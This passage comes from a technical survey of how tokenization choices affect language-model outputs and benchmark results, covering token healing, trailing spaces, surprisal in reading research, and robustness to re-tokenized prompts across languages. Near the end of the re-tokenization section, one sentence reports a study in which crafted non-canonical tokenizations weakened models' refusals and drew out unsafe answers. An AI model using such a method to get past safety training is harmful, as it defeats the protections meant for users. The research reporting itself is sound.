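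Token healing can also fail when the removed token is longer than the one the model would normally use. Qwen encodes the German word "Eigelb" ("egg yolk") as " E", "igel" and "b". If a prompt ends in " Ei" and the tokenizer encodes this as one token, the simple version of token healing removes it and accepts only tokens that begin with " Ei", which excludes " E". Athiwaratkun and colleagues avoid this by also allowing shorter tokens that match the beginning of the removed text, then requiring the next tokens to match the rest.

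### Exact sampling

Exact methods avoid having to decide how many tokens to remove. They consider every token sequence whose text begins with the prompt, including those in which the last token extends beyond it. Let *Y* be a token sequence generated by the model and *s* the text of the prompt. The methods then compute the following probability for each sequence *t*:

*P*(*Y* = *t* | decode(*Y*) begins with *s*)

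In principle, one could let the model generate texts from scratch and keep only those that begin with the prompt. These texts would have the right probabilities, whatever tokens the model used to write them. But almost none would begin with the prompt, so this would take far too long. Practical methods search for the likely token sequences instead.

For "Hello, worl", the probability that the next letter is d is

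*P*(d | "Hello, worl") = *P*(text begins with "Hello, world") / *P*(text begins with "Hello, worl")

Each probability on the right is a sum over token sequences. Vieira and colleagues list the most likely sequences for "Hello, worl". The one that ends in " world" has 98.2% of the total probability, and the one that ends in " worldwide" has 0.7%. Both continue the prompt with "d", so the method gives the expected answer. A long text has a huge number of possible token sequences, but a few of them usually have nearly all the probability.

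Hayase and colleagues developed a method of this kind called ByteSampler. It considers only canonical sequences and arranges them in a tree, so that sequences with the same beginning share a branch. Xu and colleagues compared it with token healing on the task of repeating a sentence. Qwen3-32B gave the following percentages of correct continuations:

| Method | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
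| No repair | 15.4 | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| Token-aligned prompt | 93.9 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| Token healing | 99.1 | 83.2 | 94.1 |
| ByteSampler | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

ByteSampler did better than the token-aligned prompt because the model could still use the last word of the original prompt. It added little computation, averaging about one extra run of the model per prompt. Token healing worked less well in German, where the right place to cut is often not one token back. The result for ByteSampler is impressive, but three of the paper's five authors helped develop it, so an independent test would be useful.

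Exact sampling is a better control than the token-aligned prompt because it removes the effect of the boundary without also removing part of the text. But it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies often restrict.

### The space before a multiple-choice answer

Researchers often test language models with multiple-choice questions. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and they compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. Some type a space after the colon and look up the probability of the token "D". Others omit the space and look up the probability of " D", which is the canonical token in this position. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found both practices in published research and tested how much the choice matters.

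The study covered 15 open models and MMLU, a set of 14,042 test questions from 57 subjects. Every model did better when the space was part of the answer token, and the difference was statistically significant for all but two. These are the accuracies for four of the models:

| Model | Space in the prompt | Space in the answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.17% | 71.31% |
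| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% |

Most of these differences are small, but they can change a ranking. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct ranked first of the 15 models when the space was in the prompt, but Qwen 2.5 72B ranked first when it was in the answer token. Some differences on other tests were much larger. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 63.3% with the space in the prompt and 75.0% with it in the answer token.

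Accuracy falls much less here than in the sentence-copying task, where it dropped by at least 60 points. The scoring method probably explains the difference. The final space may make A, B, C and D all much less probable, but researchers compare these letters only with one another. The model's answer therefore stays the same unless the space changes some of the probabilities by a larger factor than others. A model that had to write its own answer could fail more often, because it might choose a token that isn't one of the four letters.

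The canonical form of the answer seems to matter more than an exact match with the list of options. Each letter in the list starts a line with no space before it, so the answer token "D" matches the "D" in the list exactly, which could have favoured the answer without a space. *Mind the Gap* tested this by adding a space before each letter in the list, and Llama 3.1 8B still did better with the space in the answer token, by 63.25% to 61.89%. Five solved examples with the same tokenization as the final answer didn't remove the difference either.

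The study also tried options numbered 1 to 4. Llama's tokenizer separates a digit from the space before it, so both versions of the prompt produce the same tokens and, as expected, the model scored 62.21% with each. This shows why researchers should check the tokens as well as the text, since a final space that affects one version of a test may have no effect on another.

The choice affects the model's confidence too. *Mind the Gap* measured this by the expected calibration error, which compares how confident a model is with how often it is right. The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

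ECE = Σ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) × |accuracy of *B*ₘ − average confidence in *B*ₘ|

where |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total number of answers. A model with an error of zero would be right 70% of the time when it was 70% confident. Putting the space in the answer token reduced the error in 12 of the 15 models. In Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 7.40 to 1.74 percentage points. A study of whether models know what they don't know could therefore reach a different conclusion because of one space.

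When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the difference in accuracy fell to about half a percentage point and was no longer statistically significant. The reasoning usually already contained an answer, so the final space had less influence.

### A chess game with a final space

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested how well language models play chess by having them play against Stockfish, a strong chess program. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), most did badly, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct played well against Stockfish's lower settings.

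*Practical consequences of tokenization details* (Cook, 2025) quotes Dynomight's observation that open models played chess "much, much worse" when the prompt ended in a space, as in "1. e4 e5 2. ", than when it stopped after "2.". The prompts gave the moves so far in standard notation, and the model had to supply the next one. In ordinary records of chess games, the space before a move belongs to the same token as the start of the move, so the final space makes the usual first token of every move unavailable.

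This explanation is convincing, but Cook gives no figures for the size of the effect. The two prompts he prints also differ in a full stop after the first number, which may be a misprint. A careful repetition would use prompts that differ only in the space and count how many games or moves the model gets right.

The space also doesn't explain the main result, that one model played much better than the others. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports Dynomight's later theory that the difference is mainly between models that continue a text and models that answer in a chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct receives the game as a text to continue, which resembles the game records it learned from. Reformatting the game as a conversation seems to make a model play much worse.

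### Measuring how predictable a word is

Psychologists and linguists use language models to study how people read. People usually read a word faster when they can predict it, so researchers compare reading times with each word's surprisal, −log *P*(word | preceding text). *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) shows that the usual way to calculate this probability is wrong for most models.

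The problem comes from the space at the start of each token. Consider the sentences "I was a matron in France" and "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 encodes "matron" as " mat" and "ron", and "mat" as " mat". The probability of "matron" is therefore

*P*(" mat") × *P*("ron" | " mat")

The probability of " mat" followed by "ron" can never be higher than the probability of " mat" alone, although "matron" makes much more sense in the sentence. The token " mat" can also begin a longer word, so its probability includes the cases in which "ron" follows.

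Suppose " mat" has a probability of 3% and "ron" follows it 90% of the time. The usual method gives "matron" 2.7% and "mat" 3%. But in nine out of ten cases, " mat" is only the beginning of "matron", so "mat" as a complete word should have about 0.3%. The usual method counts the "matron" cases twice, and Oh and Schuler prove that the probabilities of all possible words can therefore add up to more than 1. The method also makes the next word, "in", seem too surprising, because 90% of the probability after " mat" goes to "ron".

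Their correction moves the space from the beginning of the word to the end:

*P*("mat␣" | "I was a␣") = *P*("␣mat" | "I was a") × *P*(space next | "I was a mat") / *P*(space next | "I was a")

Here ␣ stands for a space, and "space next" means that the next token begins with one. The correction requires no change to the model and little extra calculation. It also matches a common type of reading experiment, in which people press a key to see each new word and so know where the current word ends.

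Oh and Schuler tested how much this matters for garden-path sentences, which mislead the reader at first. In "When the guests left the room turned quiet", most readers take "the room" as the place the guests left and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "turned". A comma after "left" would prevent this. Earlier research had found that surprisal predicts a much smaller delay than people show. The correction made the predicted delay on the two words following "turned" even smaller, so the models fit human reading less well than researchers had thought.

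Punctuation is part of the reason. In the misleading version of the sentence, GPT-2 assigns a high probability to a comma after "room", so a space there is improbable. The usual method adds the surprise of that space to the next word, "turned", while the corrected method adds it to "room".

The correction also made surprisal a worse predictor of reading times for ordinary texts, especially with models at an early stage of training. But Oh and Schuler note that another study, by Pimentel and Meister, found small improvements with fully trained models on the same texts. They suspect that the results differ because the studies used different statistical models. The usual word probabilities are therefore clearly wrong, but it is less clear how much this has affected conclusions about human reading.

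This problem is related to the partial token problem, in which a forced boundary makes the right continuation too improbable, as with "processin". Here, the researcher instead reads the probability of a whole token as if it were the probability of a word. The probability of the token " mat" includes that of "matron", because GPT-2 uses " mat" to write it, but not that of longer words that have their own tokens. It is therefore neither the probability of the word "mat" nor the probability that the continuation begins with those letters. Exact methods such as the one by Vieira and colleagues can calculate both.

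### Chat prompts and answers that the experimenter begins

Chatbot users rarely encounter these problems. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, as Mistral AI's *Tokenization* explains, and special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. The tokenizer never joins these markers to ordinary text. When a user's message ends in a space or an unfinished word, a marker follows it, and the model starts its answer with a new token. The user's last token may be unusual, but the model doesn't have to complete it, and models handle unfamiliar tokens much better when they are only part of the input.

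The protection disappears when the experimenter writes the beginning of the model's answer. Researchers do this to make a model answer in a particular format, or to see how it continues from a given statement. *Mind the Gap* tested four instruction-tuned models with replies that began with "Answer:". On MMLU, all four did better when the prompt left out the final space, but by at most 1.5 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, the gain for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was 2.2 points.

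Code is more vulnerable because many of its tokens combine punctuation marks. *Feature request*, a post on the user forum of the model-hosting company Groq, gives an example in which the user begins the answer with "def quicksort(values)". The usual next character is a colon, but the tokenizer normally combines it with the closing bracket in one token. The model may therefore add a description of the function's output instead. If a researcher counted this as a preference for a programming style, the result would partly reflect where the prompt ended.

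The same could happen when researchers cut off a model's chain of thought and let the model continue, for example to find out whether it has already settled on an answer. If they cut after a set number of characters, they may split a token, and that alone may change the model's next words. There seems to be little direct research on how often this distorts the results. Researchers can avoid the problem by cutting after a complete token and keeping the model's original token IDs. If they have only the text, they can try several nearby cutting points and check whether the model's answer stays the same.

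## Twenty benchmarks read through unfamiliar tokens

An odd token boundary does the most harm at the end of a prompt, because the model has to continue from it. Odd boundaries inside the prompt do much less harm, because the model only has to read them. Zheng and colleagues measured how well the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B handle odd boundaries inside the prompt on 20 standard benchmarks.

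The benchmark results matter for any experiment that uses re-tokenization as a control. If a model couldn't read re-tokenized text, a behaviour might disappear only because the model didn't understand the prompt.

### How to draw a random tokenization

The main test used character-level tokenization, which is deterministic, and random tokenization. The random method splits each canonical token separately. It picks a piece from the vocabulary that starts the token, then one that continues it, and so on until the end of the token. The first piece can be the whole token, so some tokens stay intact.

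An even choice at each step would make some results more likely than others. Suppose the token is "hug" and the vocabulary also contains "h", "u", "g" and "ug". The word then has three tokenizations: hug, h·ug and h·u·g. The first piece is either "hug" or "h", so an even choice would leave the word whole half the time and give the other two a quarter each. To make all three equally likely, the algorithm counts the ways to finish the token. If *W*(*i*) is the number of ways to finish it from position *i*, the next piece ends at position *j* with probability

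*P*(*i* → *j*) = *W*(*j*) / *W*(*i*)

For "hug", *W* is 3 at the start and 2 after "h". The algorithm therefore picks "h" with probability 2/3 and then "ug" with probability 1/2, so h·ug has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. In longer tokens the intermediate counts cancel in the same way, so every tokenization has probability 1/*W*(0).

There are far more ways to split a long token into many short pieces than into a few long ones, so a tokenization drawn uniformly at random usually consists of short pieces. If every substring of an eight-letter token were in the vocabulary, the token would have 128 tokenizations, only eight of them with fewer than three pieces. The average would be 4.5 pieces, or less than two letters per piece, so a random tokenization is closer to single characters than readers might expect from the name.

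To vary the fineness of the cuts, Zheng and colleagues also used a method from *BPE-Dropout* (2019). It runs the usual BPE merges, but at each step it ignores each available merge with probability *p*. With *p* = 0 the result is canonical, and with *p* = 1 it consists of single characters. If the tokenizer builds "hug" by joining u and g and then adding h, the methods give these probabilities:

| Result | Random tokenization | BPE-dropout, *p* = 0.1 | BPE-dropout, *p* = 0.5 | Character-level |
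|---|---|---|---|---|
| hug | 33.3% | 81% | 25% | 0% |
| h·ug | 33.3% | 9% | 25% | 0% |
| h·u·g | 33.3% | 10% | 50% | 100% |

BPE-dropout can also produce pieces that cross a canonical boundary. If a tokenizer normally splits "the" into th·e, skipping the merge of t and h may let h and e merge instead, giving t·he. The random method can't produce this, because it only cuts inside existing tokens.

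BPE-dropout is designed for training, where it shows a model many tokenizations of the same word. *StochasTok* (2025) does this by repeatedly splitting tokens, much as the random method does. The models in the benchmark test had no such training, so their tolerance of unfamiliar tokens must come from something else.

### Retention on the benchmarks

Retention is the score on re-tokenized input divided by the score on canonical input. Llama solved 82.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with canonical tokens, 70.3% with random ones and 66.0% with one token per character. Its retention on this benchmark is therefore 70.3/82.0 = 85.7% for random and 66.0/82.0 = 80.5% for character-level tokenization. The overall figure for a model is the average of these ratios over all 20 benchmarks:

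| Model | Random | Character-level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. Here is the retention for character-level tokens on six of them:

| Benchmark | Task | Qwen | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about a given passage | 100% | 94% | 90% |
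| TOFU | General knowledge, short answers | 98% | 101% | 71% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 90% | 80% | 52% |
| MMLU | Multiple choice in many subjects | 90% | 65% | 51% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most natural continuation | 91% | 66% | 41% |
| Winograd | Deciding what a pronoun refers to | 63% | 83% | 74% |

DROP includes a passage with each question, which may help a model make sense of unfamiliar tokens. Qwen, the most robust model overall, did worst on Winograd, where its accuracy fell from 72.4% to 45.8%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A model can therefore handle unfamiliar tokens well on average and still fail on a particular kind of prompt.

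Retention also looks better than it should on multiple-choice tests, because a model that understands nothing still gets some answers right. On HellaSwag, OLMo fell from 68.0% to 28.2%. Its retention is 41%, but with four options guessing alone would score about 25%. A fairer measure subtracts the guessing score from both numbers:

(28.2 − 25) / (68.0 − 25) = 7%

By this measure OLMo lost nearly all of its ability on the test. The correction makes little difference where a model's score barely fell. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correction lowers Qwen's character-level retention only from 97% to 96%.

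All three models retained more of their performance on benchmarks with short written answers than on multiple-choice ones. For Llama with character-level tokens, average retention was 82.7% and 76.8%. Since guessing raises the multiple-choice figures, the real difference is probably larger. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from reading back its own reply as it writes, because the reply is in canonical tokens. The instructions may also have contributed, because the multiple-choice prompts told the models to give only the answer, without reasoning.

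### Finer cuts and stronger models

Zheng and colleagues applied BPE-dropout with *p* from 0.1 to 0.9 to test how retention changes as text is split into more tokens. They grouped the results by length ratio, the number of tokens divided by the number in the canonical tokenization. If "hug" is normally one token, h·u·g has a ratio of 3. Retention generally fell as the ratio rose, and the trend in the average across tasks was statistically significant (*p* = 0.003). Ghosh and Jyothi likewise found that character-level tokenization hurt performance more than random tokenization in every model and task they tested.

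The most accurate of the three models was also the most tolerant, and the least accurate was the least tolerant. Three models from different developers are weak evidence for a general rule, because they differ in much besides ability. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, provide a better comparison, with models of different sizes from the same family. The table gives their accuracy on ARC-Easy, a simpler set of science questions:

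| Model | Canonical | Character-level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 89.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 92.3% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B-It | 87.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 83.5% | 25.1% |

Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger models lost far less accuracy. In contrast, Xu and colleagues found that larger models did no better than small ones on prompts that end inside a token. A larger model may predict canonical tokens more rigidly and still be better at reading non-canonical ones. Size alone is not enough, however, because the Mistral model is as large as the biggest Qwen model in the table and its accuracy still fell to about the level of guessing.

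### Two tasks that improved and one that got worse

For some tasks, the canonical tokenization isn't the best. Besides the gains in arithmetic and letter counting, Zheng and colleagues found two tasks on which Llama did better with one token per character. In the first, the model received a random five-letter string such as "isman" and had to write five words whose first letters spell it. Its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.4%. In the second, it read a piece of code and chose which of four descriptions matched it. Accuracy on these 4,800 questions, which covered six programming languages, rose from 68.6% to 82.9%.

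Llama, Qwen and OLMo all scored lower on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling tasks, although it ought to benefit at least as much as the acronyms. Llama's score fell by 15.3 points, from 68.0% to 52.7%, Qwen's by 8.8 points and OLMo's by 5.7.

Part of the explanation may be that CUTE tests models on manipulating the words in a sentence as well as letters. Separate letters don't help with the word tasks, and the unfamiliar tokens still make the prompt harder to read. Zheng and colleagues report only a total score, which could hide a gain on the letter questions. OLMo's results hint at such a gain. Character-level tokens hurt it more than random ones on most benchmarks, but on CUTE it lost 5.7 points with character-level tokens and 10.2 with random ones. The other two models don't show this reversal.

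The tasks also differ in what the model has to write. An acronym requires only the first letter of each word, whereas a question about changing a string may require the model to spell out the whole result in its usual tokens. An experiment could separate these explanations by re-tokenizing only the string and leaving the instructions in canonical tokens. If the score then rose, the loss would have come mainly from re-tokenizing the instructions.

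The result for code is harder to explain by spelling, because choosing a description of a program depends on what the program does, and its letters seem to matter little. Zheng and colleagues suggest that characters give the model more direct access to cues in the text. Alternatively, the extra tokens may have let the model do more computation, a possibility that Singh and Strouse had to rule out for commas in addition problems. Random tokenization also produces more tokens, so it would be a useful comparison, but the published results for this task cover only character-level tokens.

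The gain may not extend to writing code. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found that OLMo-2-7B failed more often on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when they re-tokenized the problems. Zheng and colleagues also chose tasks where they expected the canonical tokens to hurt performance, and reported the gains only for Llama. Their results show that another tokenization can be better, but not how often it is.

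### Why chat models can answer and base models can't

Base models process re-tokenized prompts in much the same way, but their replies become incoherent. Zheng and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo 2 and of Tülu 3, which is a Llama base model trained further. The first step after the base model is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers. Later steps include training on which answers people prefer.

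Each version received general requests in character-level tokens. The spelling score was the share of words in the reply that appear in a list of 10,000 common English words. The base models scored at most 0.317. One of them, asked for a recipe for a flatbread called canjeero, began "I aam glade tio hear". The reply was garbled but later mentioned having guests at home, as the request had, so the model had evidently understood some of the request. Supervised fine-tuning alone removed most of the misspelling.

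To find out what in the fine-tuning made the difference, they trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on instructions and answers, and then repeated the training with one change at a time:

| Change to the training | Replies to character-level prompts |
|---|---|
| None | Fluent (spelling score 0.786) |
| The model also learns to predict the instructions | Fluent |
| "Question:" and "Answer:" replace the usual chat markers | Fluent |
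| Nothing marks where the instruction ends and the answer begins | Garbled (0.070) |
| Chat markers remain, but they separate two parts of one answer | Garbled (0.181) |

The last two rows suggest that the model needs a marked break between prompt and reply, with a different speaker on each side. When the markers interrupted a single text, the model learned to continue in the same style, including the mistakes. The untrained base models also received the words "Question:" and "Answer:", so those words aren't enough without training that teaches the model that an answer needn't resemble the question.

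These experiments used one small model and one set of training data. Jain and colleagues add evidence that some of the tolerance develops earlier. They followed OLMo-2-7B through its initial training and compared its hidden states for different tokenizations of the same programming problem. At the last token of the prompt, the average difference from the canonical version shrank as training went on, so the base model was apparently already learning that different tokens can spell the same text. The exception was the final layer, which leads directly to the output, where the difference grew.

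In the HumanEval results, success with re-tokenized prompts rose sharply at the fine-tuning stage, but so did success with canonical ones. Some of the improvement therefore reflects better programming ability rather than greater tolerance of unfamiliar tokens. The base models' garbled spelling is clearer evidence of a specific fault, since base models normally spell English words correctly.

### Unfamiliar tokens and misspelled words

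Zheng and colleagues think that base and chat models both process re-tokenized words as if they were misspelled. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces more misspellings, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written.

To check this, they gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B the same repetition and misspelling tests as the instruction-tuned version, with 500 common words. It repeated 90.8% of the re-tokenized words correctly, about as many as the instruction-tuned version. It was also no better than that version at distinguishing a correctly spelled word split into characters, such as "farmer", from a real misspelling in canonical tokens, such as "farme". Even after ten solved examples, it picked out the misspelling 48.2% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the instruction-tuned version and 50% expected from guessing.

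A plausible reason for the confusion is that a misspelled word seldom has its own vocabulary entry, so the tokenizer breaks it into fragments. When a common word appears in fragments in the training data, the cause is therefore usually a typing error.

Accuracy near 50% doesn't quite establish this, though. A model that always took the re-tokenized word for the misspelled one would be wrong every time. The result suggests that both words looked about equally wrong to the model, or that it couldn't do the task. Asking the same question with both words in canonical tokens would show how well it can spot misspellings in general. The instruction-tuned model also scored slightly better than chance, at 55.8%, which would be unlikely from guessing alone if there was one question for each of the 500 words.

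Jain and colleagues compared re-tokenization with typing errors, which they introduced into the HumanEval problems by doubling letters or replacing them with their neighbours on the keyboard. OLMo-2-7B solved more problems with these errors than with re-tokenized prompts. They attribute this to the model trying a wider range of solutions when the words themselves change. The errors may also have disrupted the prompts less, because each one altered a single letter, while re-tokenization could break a word into many pieces.

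### How the early layers reassemble words

Ordinary text already forces a model to assemble words from fragments. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7B splits "northeastern" into n·ort·he·astern, and none of these pieces means north or east. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify nearby tokens from a hidden state. The probes worked well in the early layers for most tokens, but at the last token of a multi-token word, information about that token and the ones before it faded quickly.

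They interpret this as a trace of the model replacing the fragments with a representation of the whole word. The evidence is indirect, since a probe may also fail because the information has changed form. They also tried to use the effect to list the words a model knows, but recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the test documents.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested reassembly more directly. They split single-token words at random into two to five pieces and gave them to Llama-2-7B after 100 tokens of normal text. At each layer, they compared the hidden state of the last piece with the starting values of every token in the vocabulary. If "cats" is split into ca·ts and the model reassembles it, the closest match at "ts" should be "cats".

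The match was correct for more than 80% of the words at layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one of the model's 32 layers. For words with typing errors, the model recovered the intended word about 40% of the time at its best layer, and 66% in at least one layer. So a model reassembles a correctly spelled word much more reliably than it repairs a misspelled one, although it may confuse the two when asked.

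To test whether the model uses the reassembled word, Kaplan and colleagues asked it for the capitals of countries. It was right 95% of the time when each country's name was a single token and 88% when they split the name in two. They then removed the feed-forward updates that carried the country's name, about 5% of the total, and accuracy fell to 41%. Removing the same number of random updates lowered it only to 74%, so the reassembled name contributed to the answer.

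Yang and colleagues found a similar process with character-level input. When they blocked attention between the characters of each canonical token in the early layers, the models recovered fewer words and answered fewer questions correctly. But the amount of recovery doesn't explain the differences in accuracy loss between model families. On ARC-Easy, at least 70% of the canonical tokens (after rounding) were recoverable at the best layer of Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 54% in Qwen2.5-7B, yet Llama lost 35.8 points and Qwen only 2.3. Recovery in the early layers was a better guide to the loss, but only within a family.

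Where a word is split also matters. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split "advanced" in two ways. Llama-2-7B predicted nearly the same next words for " ad" + "vanced" as for the whole token, such as "technology". For " advance" + "d", which looks more sensible to a human reader, it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word like "draft" or "diet".

They traced the process to an early layer, where attention passes a weak signal from the first piece to the last and the feed-forward part combines the two. These tests used words without context, which probably makes failures more common than in a full sentence. The results still show why an experimenter should try several tokenizations, since a single one may break an important word badly.

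### Behaviour that survives re-tokenization

A model with high retention processes a re-tokenized prompt almost as well as the original. If it still shows the same odd behaviour, the canonical tokenization is unlikely to be the cause. With a model like OLMo, whose retention is much lower, the disappearance of a behaviour would be hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to process the question correctly.

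Reassembly limits the first conclusion. Suppose a model has learned to associate the token " cat" with a certain response. If it receives " c" and "at" instead, its early layers may rebuild something close to the usual representation of " cat", and the association can still take effect. The experiment then rules out the position of the cuts as the cause, but not what the model has learned about a word that normally has its own token. It also doesn't test the tokens of the reply, which are usually canonical however the prompt is tokenized.

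If the behaviour changes, the model may be responding to what looks like a badly typed prompt. Most of the 20 benchmarks can't detect this, because they measure only whether an answer is correct. AlpacaEval instead uses another language model to compare whole replies. Replies to character-level prompts won 48.2% of these comparisons for Qwen and 42.5% for Llama, where 50% would mean they were as good as replies to canonical prompts. That is a modest loss of quality, but the win rates don't show whether the model's tone or opinions changed. A prompt with real misspellings, in canonical tokens, would be a useful comparison. If it changed the behaviour in the same way, the apparent carelessness could be responsible.

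Zheng and colleagues cite a more serious example from safety training, a 2025 study by Geh and colleagues in which specially chosen non-canonical tokenizations led models to produce unsafe answers. The models still processed the requests correctly, but their learned tendency to refuse had weakened. Re-tokenization can therefore remove a trained behaviour even when the model can still process the prompt correctly.

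## The same test in other languages and with other tokenizers

Zheng and colleagues ran their benchmarks in English, a favourable case because English text makes up much of the data used to build vocabularies and spaces separate its words. Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar test in 27 languages, including Basque, Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Chinese, to see whether models tolerate unfamiliar tokens equally well in all of them.

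### Larger losses outside English

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Two of the six tests require short answers: MGSM contains school mathematics problems, and in MLQA the model has to find an answer in a passage. The other four are multiple-choice. Belebele tests reading comprehension, and the rest are multilingual versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag.

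The table gives the relative drop, the percentage of its canonical score that a model lost (100% minus retention). The figures for random tokenization are averages over five draws.

| Test | Llama 8B, random | Llama 8B, characters | Qwen 8B, random | Qwen 8B, characters | Gemma 12B, random | Gemma 12B, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 27.5 | 48.7 | 19.9 | 21.9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| MLQA | 24.4 | 41.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 14.7 | 15.7 |
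| Global-MMLU-Lite | 20.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 18.7 |
| Multi-ARC | 24.3 | 41.2 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 9.9 | 26.7 |
| Multi-HellaSwag | 25.8 | 43.8 | 12.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 27.3 |
| Belebele | 20.2 | 35.6 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 7.4 | 19.6 |
| **Average** | **23.8** | **41.0** | **11.4** | **16.1** | **9.9** | **20.9** |

The English study tested the same Llama model, which lost 12.3% with random tokenizations and 20.6% with character-level tokenization. Its losses across the 27 languages were about twice as large. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different benchmarks and different methods of random tokenization. Zheng and colleagues only split canonical tokens, while Ghosh and Jyothi sampled uniformly from all tokenizations of the whole text, which can also remove boundaries between canonical tokens.

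Llama and Qwen had nearly the same average accuracy with canonical tokens (63.9% and 64.7%), but Llama lost more than twice as much accuracy with unfamiliar ones. A model's accuracy with canonical tokens therefore doesn't fully determine how well it tolerates unfamiliar tokens. Within the Qwen3 family, however, larger models tolerated them somewhat better. On MLQA, the drop with random tokens was 14.6% for the model with 4 billion parameters and 10.8% for the one with 14 billion.

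The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on Global-MMLU-Lite, a multiple-choice test, rose from 25.9% to about 33% when its prompts had random tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi attribute this to the model's failure to follow the instruction to answer with a single letter. From the scores alone, a reader might have concluded that unfamiliar tokens improved the model's knowledge.

Re-tokenized text usually has more tokens, so the extra length might explain the losses. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi used non-canonical tokenizations whose length was within 5% of the canonical one. They report that the loss largely persists, but it appears to shrink by more than half. With up to 5% more tokens, accuracy on Multi-ARC fell by an average of 2.8 points in 24 languages. Qwen, which was apparently also the model in this check, lost 6.7 points with unrestricted random tokenization. This difference doesn't prove that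 extra length causes part of the loss, because text with nearly the same number of tokens also keeps more of its original token boundaries.

The languages differed widely in this check. English lost 0.1 points and Hungarian 7.8.

### How finely the tokenizer already splits a language

Ghosh and Jyothi relate these differences to the number of tokens per word under canonical tokenization. Vocabularies contain fewer long tokens for some languages, so the tokenizer splits their words into more pieces. They expected further splitting to hurt performance more in these languages.

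They tested this on Multi-ARC with a logistic regression, which estimated how strongly two factors predicted a correct answer after re-tokenization. The factors were whether the model had answered the same question correctly with canonical tokens and the number of tokens per word. In English, the coefficient for tokens per word was −1.11, so each additional token per word multiplied the odds of a correct answer by e^−1.11, or about 0.33. The multiplier was 0.38 in Chinese, but 0.86 in Italian and 0.87 in Basque, where the number of tokens per word made little difference.

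These regressions compare questions within one language, so they can't show why accuracy falls more in one language than in another. Questions with more tokens per word may also contain rarer words. Qwen's accuracy fell less in English, French and Russian than in Basque and Hungarian, but these languages probably also differ in how much training text they have. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they can't separate these causes.

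They left Bengali, Gujarati, Armenian, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu out of the main analysis. Qwen's tokenizer already splits text in these languages almost into single characters, so few other tokenizations are possible. Llama doesn't officially support them, which left only Gemma for a meaningful test. The table compares Qwen and Gemma in four of the languages, with typical numbers of tokenizations for a sentence and accuracy on Multi-ARC:

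| Language | Qwen: tokenizations | Qwen: canonical → characters | Gemma: tokenizations | Gemma: canonical → characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 13 | 54.3% → 52.8% | 10⁶⁰ | 60.8% → 50.3% |
| Bengali | 3,400 | 57.7% → 53.0% | 10⁶⁴ | 65.6% → 47.0% |
| Tamil | 10¹⁰ | 36.1% → 31.8% | 10⁷² | 40.8% → 31.3% |
| Telugu | 10¹⁷ | 42.7% → 42.0% | 10⁵⁶ | 44.8% → 36.0% |

Qwen's input had hardly changed in Gujarati and Telugu, but its small losses in those languages would have made it look unusually robust. Many Armenian sentences had only one possible tokenization.

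A control run only in English can therefore mislead when the behaviour also occurs in other languages. If a model stops showing the behaviour in re-tokenized Hungarian, it may not have understood the prompt, even if its retention in English is high. And if Qwen keeps showing the behaviour in re-tokenized Gujarati, this is little evidence about the role of tokens, because the prompt has nearly the same tokens as before. The researcher has to measure both retention and the number of changed tokens in the language of the experiment.

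### Whether short answers suffer more than multiple choice

The two studies seem to disagree about which kind of test is more sensitive to tokenization changes. Zheng and colleagues found higher retention on short-answer tests, while Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that these tests are more sensitive than multiple-choice ones.

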